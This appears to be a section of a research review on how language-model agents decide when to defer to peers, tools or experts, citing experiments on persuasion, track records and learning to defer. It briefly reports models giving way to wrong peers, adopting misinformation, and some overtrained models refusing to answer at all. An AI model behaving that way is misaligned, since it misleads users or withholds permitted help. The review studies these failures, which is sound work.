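Reasoning before answering helped only on some subjects. Hussain and Nielbo sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into 20 where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and accounting, and 37 that depend mainly on recall. Reasoning raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6 on the first group, but changed neither much on the second.

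Even when a question can be worked out in principle, the model has to work it out correctly for reasoning to help it defer selectively. On GPQA, where the models alone were right only 37% of the time, reasoning raised Resistance by 4.7 points but lowered Receptivity by 10. Critical learners in models of cultural evolution have the same weakness, because they do well only if their check is accurate.

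The evidence for the gain is promising but thin. The plausible range for the rise in Receptivity runs from 0.4 to 19.2 points. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, although a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. They also did not test what the models would have answered after reasoning without any peers. Some of the "accepted" corrections may be mistakes that the models would have fixed by themselves, which would improve accuracy but not deference.

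Hussain and Nielbo recommend that an agent work out its answer before it sees anyone else's. Their experiment didn't test this, because the models saw their peers' answers first. The advice still seems good, since Batra and colleagues found that many agents favour their peers' answer before they start to reason.

A check of this kind should carry over to new sources better than most methods, because it tests the answer rather than its source. It doesn't work for questions the model can't work out. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a tool to help there, but have not tested this. The agent would then have to decide whether to believe the tool, and agents often believe tools too readily.

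### Judging a source by its record

When an agent can't check an answer, it may still be able to check the source's earlier answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models five earlier questions with each peer's answers, followed by a new question. The models weren't told which earlier answers were correct, so they had to judge for themselves which peers had been right.

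Rewarding correct answers did not teach small models to use this record. In one experiment, one peer was always right and the other always wrong, and the model could also read their reasoning on the new question. After training, a small Qwen model got 86.5% of maths problems right. When the peers swapped roles on the new question, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong, it still got 81.1%. It had apparently learned to pick the more convincing argument and mostly ignore the record. When both peers were wrong, it got only 48.7%.

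Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. They first gave the model only the record and had it summarize how reliable each peer was. They then gave it the new question, the peers' answers and its own summary, but not the record. In a test with one peer that was always right and three that were always wrong, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 84.4% to 96.7%.

The improvement reversed when the record stopped being a good guide. If the peer with the best record gave a wrong answer and a previously bad peer gave the right one, Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.7%, far below what it scored without any record. It gained about 12 points when the record held and lost about 38 when it didn't, so using the record pays only if such reversals occur in fewer than a quarter of cases. GPT-5-mini gained much less from the record but also lost much less, falling only from 85.6% to 81.1%. (Each of these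 figures comes from 90 questions.)

The method can handle a source that is new to the model, provided the model has a few of the source's earlier answers and knows enough to judge them. Weaker models, which most need a reliable peer, are therefore the worst at identifying one. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash identified the best of four peers more than 90% of the time, while a trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

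Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make agents rely too much on a peer that later fails or that an attacker takes over. They also tested having the model work out its own answer separately and consider it alongside the peers' answers. This improved accuracy considerably when every peer was wrong, but left it far below normal.

### Training with good and bad sources mixed

Developers can also train a model on examples of both good and bad persuasion. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or led to later in the conversation. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples where the model should hold firm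 and where it should give way.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended up with the right answer after each kind of training.

| Training examples | Started right, other speaker wrong | Started wrong, other speaker right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only giving way | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only holding firm | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

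Balanced training made the model better at both keeping right answers and accepting corrections, which the instructions that Hussain and Nielbo tested did not. Training only on holding firm almost eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction, and some of the models trained this way refused to answer at all. Two smaller models also became much better at keeping right answers after balanced training, but their acceptance of corrections rose slightly in one and fell by six points in the other.

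Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined how the smaller Llama model decided when to switch answers. They could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. So the training seems to have taught the model to make better use of its own knowledge rather than to judge speakers.

This selectivity should carry over to new sources, and the results suggest it does. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on trivia discussions adopted misinformation in 23% of cases on other question sets, down from 61%. Selectivity should help much less when a false answer seems more plausible to the model than the true one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test documents or tools, and when Varlamov and colleagues trained models on a mixture of right and wrong tool results, only some models improved.

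Training a model with both good and bad sources isn't enough if it has no way to tell them apart. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on quizzes with simulated peers. The best version was more accurate overall than the original models, but its accuracy fell more when peers were present.

The design of the quizzes may be part of the reason. A peer's record showed how often it had agreed with the model, not how often it had been right. The program chose at random whether the peer would support or oppose the model on the next question. Because a peer's past behavior did not predict what it would do next, a model could earn no extra reward by learning whom to trust.

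### Learning from what others do

*Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. The learner sees its own rewards and other agents' choices, but not their rewards. Those agents may be experts, beginners or agents with different goals.

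The learner estimates each agent's habits, how consistent they are, and how well they fit its own experience. Suppose one agent nearly always picks option A, another nearly always picks B, and a third picks at random. The third agent's choices carry no information, so the learner can disregard that agent before gaining much experience of its own. The learner's own rewards then show whether A or B suits it better. If B is best only for the second agent, the learner will find this out by trying B.

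Mirzaei and colleagues proved that the learner eventually settles on the best option. In simulations, it learned faster by watching others, even when none of them was an expert and some chose badly or at random. The method needs no list of trusted sources, so it should work with new ones. But the learner gets a reward after every choice, which an assistant answering factual questions usually doesn't. The proof also assumes that the average rewards never change.

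People can judge from a few of someone's actions whether that person is worth watching. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), 222 participants played a treasure hunt in which several wizards stood on a map and only one had the charm the player needed. At each step, a player could pay a little to watch another character move or pay more to move themselves. The other character knew where everything was, but might be seeking a different treasure.

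On one map, players watched the other character for about three steps, and for about seven after the experimenters added two more wizards. On another map, they stopped after about four steps, once it was clear that the other character was heading for a treasure that didn't require the same charm. A model that infers the other character's goal, then weighs watching against searching alone, predicted people's watching times with a correlation of 0.83. Versions without either ability fitted poorly.

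This kind of reasoning could protect an agent from a well-informed source with different interests, which its record of accuracy wouldn't reveal. However, the players knew that the other character was an expert, and it wasn't trying to deceive them. The experiment also tested people, so we don't know whether a language model would be equally selective in the same game.

### Handing a decision to an expert

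In research on "learning to defer", a system learns both to make predictions and to recognise when to pass a case to a human expert. The best rule is to pass the case on if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system. The difficult part is estimating how likely the expert is to be right, and most of this work assumes that this likelihood stays the same over time.

Suppose a system is right 88% of the time and a radiologist is right 95% of the time in the morning and 80% in the evening. The radiologist's average is 87.5%, so a system that uses only the average will decide every case itself and be right 88% of the time. A system that defers to the radiologist in the morning and decides the evening cases itself will be right 91.5% of the time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a real example of such a change, a study of 197 radiologists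 reading mammograms in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a system that takes account of when a case arrives and whether the expert's recent decisions were right. In one test, it sorted photographs with help from simulated experts, whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people who had labelled the same kind of photograph. With these experts, the new system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than a standard one. When Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were similar, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

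However, most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern, such as when accuracy tended to fall. Without information about recent decisions, the system still gained 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points. Learning this pattern is useful only while the expert keeps to it.

When an expert's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for five cases, the system's advantage shrank to 2.4, 0.7 and 0.2 points. Information about recent decisions mattered more during the drop but made up for only part of the loss. Mou and colleagues also ran the system for longer than it had trained for and lowered the expert's accuracy by 10 points during the extra period. The system remained 8.2 points better than the standard system with one expert but was 1.6 points worse with another.

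Other work deals with experts who are new to the system. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) trains a system on many experts so that it can adapt to an unfamiliar one after seeing a few of their decisions. The method worked for recognising traffic signs and diagnosing skin lesions, but the paper leaves experts who change after training to future research. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the system keeps learning as it works, so experts can join or leave and their accuracy can vary. It finds out whether an expert was right only if it chose that expert, and it needs a consistent standard of truth to judge how reliable each expert is.

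If a system learns only from the cases it hands over, and it stops consulting an expert whose accuracy has dropped, it gets no evidence when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check. Suppose the system is right 88% of the time and the expert has fallen to 70%. Handing over one case in 20 then lowers accuracy by 0.9 points. If the expert later returns to 95%, a system that detects the recovery can raise its accuracy from 88% to 95% by handing over every case again.
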